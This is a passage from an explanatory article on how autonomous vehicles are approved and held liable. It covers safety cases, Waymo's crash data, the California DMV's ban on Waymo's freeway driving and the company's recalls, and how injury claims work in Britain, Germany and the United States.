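| Stage in late 2026 | Commercial services in many cities | Approval possible in small numbers | Permits for pilots; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

### What the authorities test

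On a test track, an assessor can push a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van and measure whether the car stops. The assessor can repeat the test exactly, but can cover only a few situations this way. A simulation can run thousands of variations in the child's speed, the light and the rain. Its results are useful only if the simulated car brakes as the real one does, so the maker has to compare some of them with results from the track.

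A safety case uses this evidence to support each claim in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For freeway driving, one claim might be that the car never enters a lane closed for construction. The maker could support that claim with simulations of different cone layouts, track tests and a procedure for updating the car's maps. A reviewer then looks for what is missing, such as a closure marked only by a police car.

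California made safety cases compulsory in rules it approved on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the maker's safety case to cover failures of parts, situations the design can't handle even when every part works, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may consult outside experts. Inside Global Tech, Covington's blog, contrasts this with the voluntary safety reports that makers can give NHTSA, which tend to be general descriptions. But California's rules don't define the "unreasonable risk" that a car must avoid, so the DMV has to decide case by case what counts as unreasonable.

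Assessors also audit the maker's safety management, for example by checking whether engineers investigate near misses and who can stop a release. EU rules require such an audit as well as tests of the vehicle.

Road data can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but learning much about rare crashes takes a lot of driving. California requires at least 100,000 test miles, half of them without a driver, before an ordinary car can enter driverless service. The US has roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles driven, so even a mediocre system might complete the required miles without one.

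The EU rules set a non-binding target of at most one death per 10 million hours of driving. To show this with 95% confidence from road data alone, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 600 million miles. Authorities therefore have to rely on the safety case when they first approve a car, and use road data to check it later.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

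The largest set of driverless road data comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. By that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had.

Companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count. The human figure is harder to establish. Waymo estimates it from crash records for the areas where its cars operate and adjusts for minor injuries that people don't report to the police. If it overestimates the unreported injuries, its cars look safer than they are. The comparison also assumes that the human drivers faced similar streets, traffic and weather.

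The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer. But the British act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Waymo's lead over such drivers would be smaller, and the 82% figure doesn't show by how much.

A gap as large as 82% would probably remain even if the benchmark had fairly large errors. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles implies only about three in 270 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would change the result a lot. The total also combines many software versions and road types, and it doesn't reflect faults that haven't yet hurt anyone.

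### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's cars had such a fault, and on 18 May 2026 they drove into construction zones on Bay Area freeways. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It later resumed the rides.

The problem came back, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released a software update on 6 November to reduce them. A few days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

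The state acted first, when the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). This wording closely follows sections 228.22 and 228.24 of the state's rules, which let the DMV restrict a permit immediately instead of giving 30 days' notice. Waymo had five days to request a hearing, but a request would not have suspended the ban. The DMV must lift the ban once Waymo convinces it that the problem is fixed.

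The DMV has no power outside California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. City rides continued. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided in the construction-zone incident, and it pointed to its safety record. But the record doesn't address the DMV's concern, because injury counts don't include near misses with road workers.

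On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA under federal law, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, and that one still had no fix on 30 November. Waymo called the recalls voluntary, which means that NHTSA had not ordered them, but US law requires a maker that finds a safety defect to report and correct it. A robotaxi recall usually means new software, and the cars can keep running in the meantime.

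The freeway ban does little about the second fault, since police officers direct traffic on city streets too. California's rules also let the DMV immediately suspend any vehicle with an open recall of its driving system, which here would be Waymo's whole fleet. Suspending the fleet would be hard to justify if human drivers would injure more people on the same trips. A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars away from events where police direct traffic, would make more sense.

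The DMV's quick action in November is encouraging, but the same fault had already led to a recall in June. One reason the fault persisted may be that the DMV doesn't have to approve new driving software. The DMV lists seven changes that need its approval, including new types of road, higher speeds and longer operating hours, but software updates are not among them. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs. The DMV could instead require evidence that an update has fixed a recalled fault before the cars return to the roads where the fault occurred.

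The state can also take permits away. California State Assembly staff note that Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. In October 2023, a human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the street. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

### When the car hits a pedestrian

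Suppose a driverless taxi turns at a junction and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The injury costs the pedestrian £100,000, and a court finds the pedestrian 20% responsible for stepping out while looking at a phone.

**Britain.** The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an authorised vehicle to pay if the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. The pedestrian doesn't have to prove a software defect. The insurer pays £80,000 and can then try to recover it from the maker, but it needs a legal ground, usually negligence or a defective product. The insurer has engineers and lawyers, so it has a better chance of proving this than the injured pedestrian would.

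A passenger hurt in the crash can claim from the insurer in the same way. If a private car has someone in the driving seat, the 2024 act protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but they must still insure the car and take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If the owner has tampered with the software, the insurer still has to pay the pedestrian, but it may recover the money from the owner.

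These rules apply only to authorised vehicles, and no vehicle will be authorised until the full scheme starts. A pedestrian hit by a car in one of the pilots would probably still have to prove that someone was careless.

**Germany.** The vehicle's keeper, here the taxi company, is liable for injuries from operating it, even if no one was careless. The pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which, again, can pursue the maker. The same rule covers cars with human drivers, so the pedestrian doesn't need to show whether a person or the software was in control, which makes the German rule simpler than the British one. German law caps the keeper's liability at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving, twice the usual limit. The pedestrian can also sue the maker under product liability law, or anyone whose negligence contributed to the injury.

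**The United States.** In California, the pedestrian would sue the taxi company, the maker or both, and would have to prove negligence or a defect. California requires makers to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Each car must also record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, which should help to show what the car detected, and the maker must keep the data for three years. Certification to federal standards is not a general defence, because the vehicle safety statute preserves most injury claims under state law.

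The best-known US verdict on automated driving, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned a car with a driver. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour with Autopilot engaged. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but McGee was supposed to watch the road. Tesla blamed McGee, a defense that had worked in an earlier trial where the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

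In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish a company and deter others, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

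The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Applying that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

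The *Benavides* verdict would help the pedestrian less than its size suggests. The jury found that Tesla's design and marketing of Autopilot had helped to make a driver inattentive, and a driverless taxi has no driver to distract. The pedestrian would need to show that the software drove badly, and US courts have little experience of deciding how well it should drive. Cruise settled with the woman its car had dragged, so no court decided the question in that case either. But a robotaxi company also couldn't share the blame with a driver, who was held 67% responsible in *Benavides*. If a jury found such a company wholly responsible for the same losses, the company would owe the full $129 million in compensation, three times Tesla's share.
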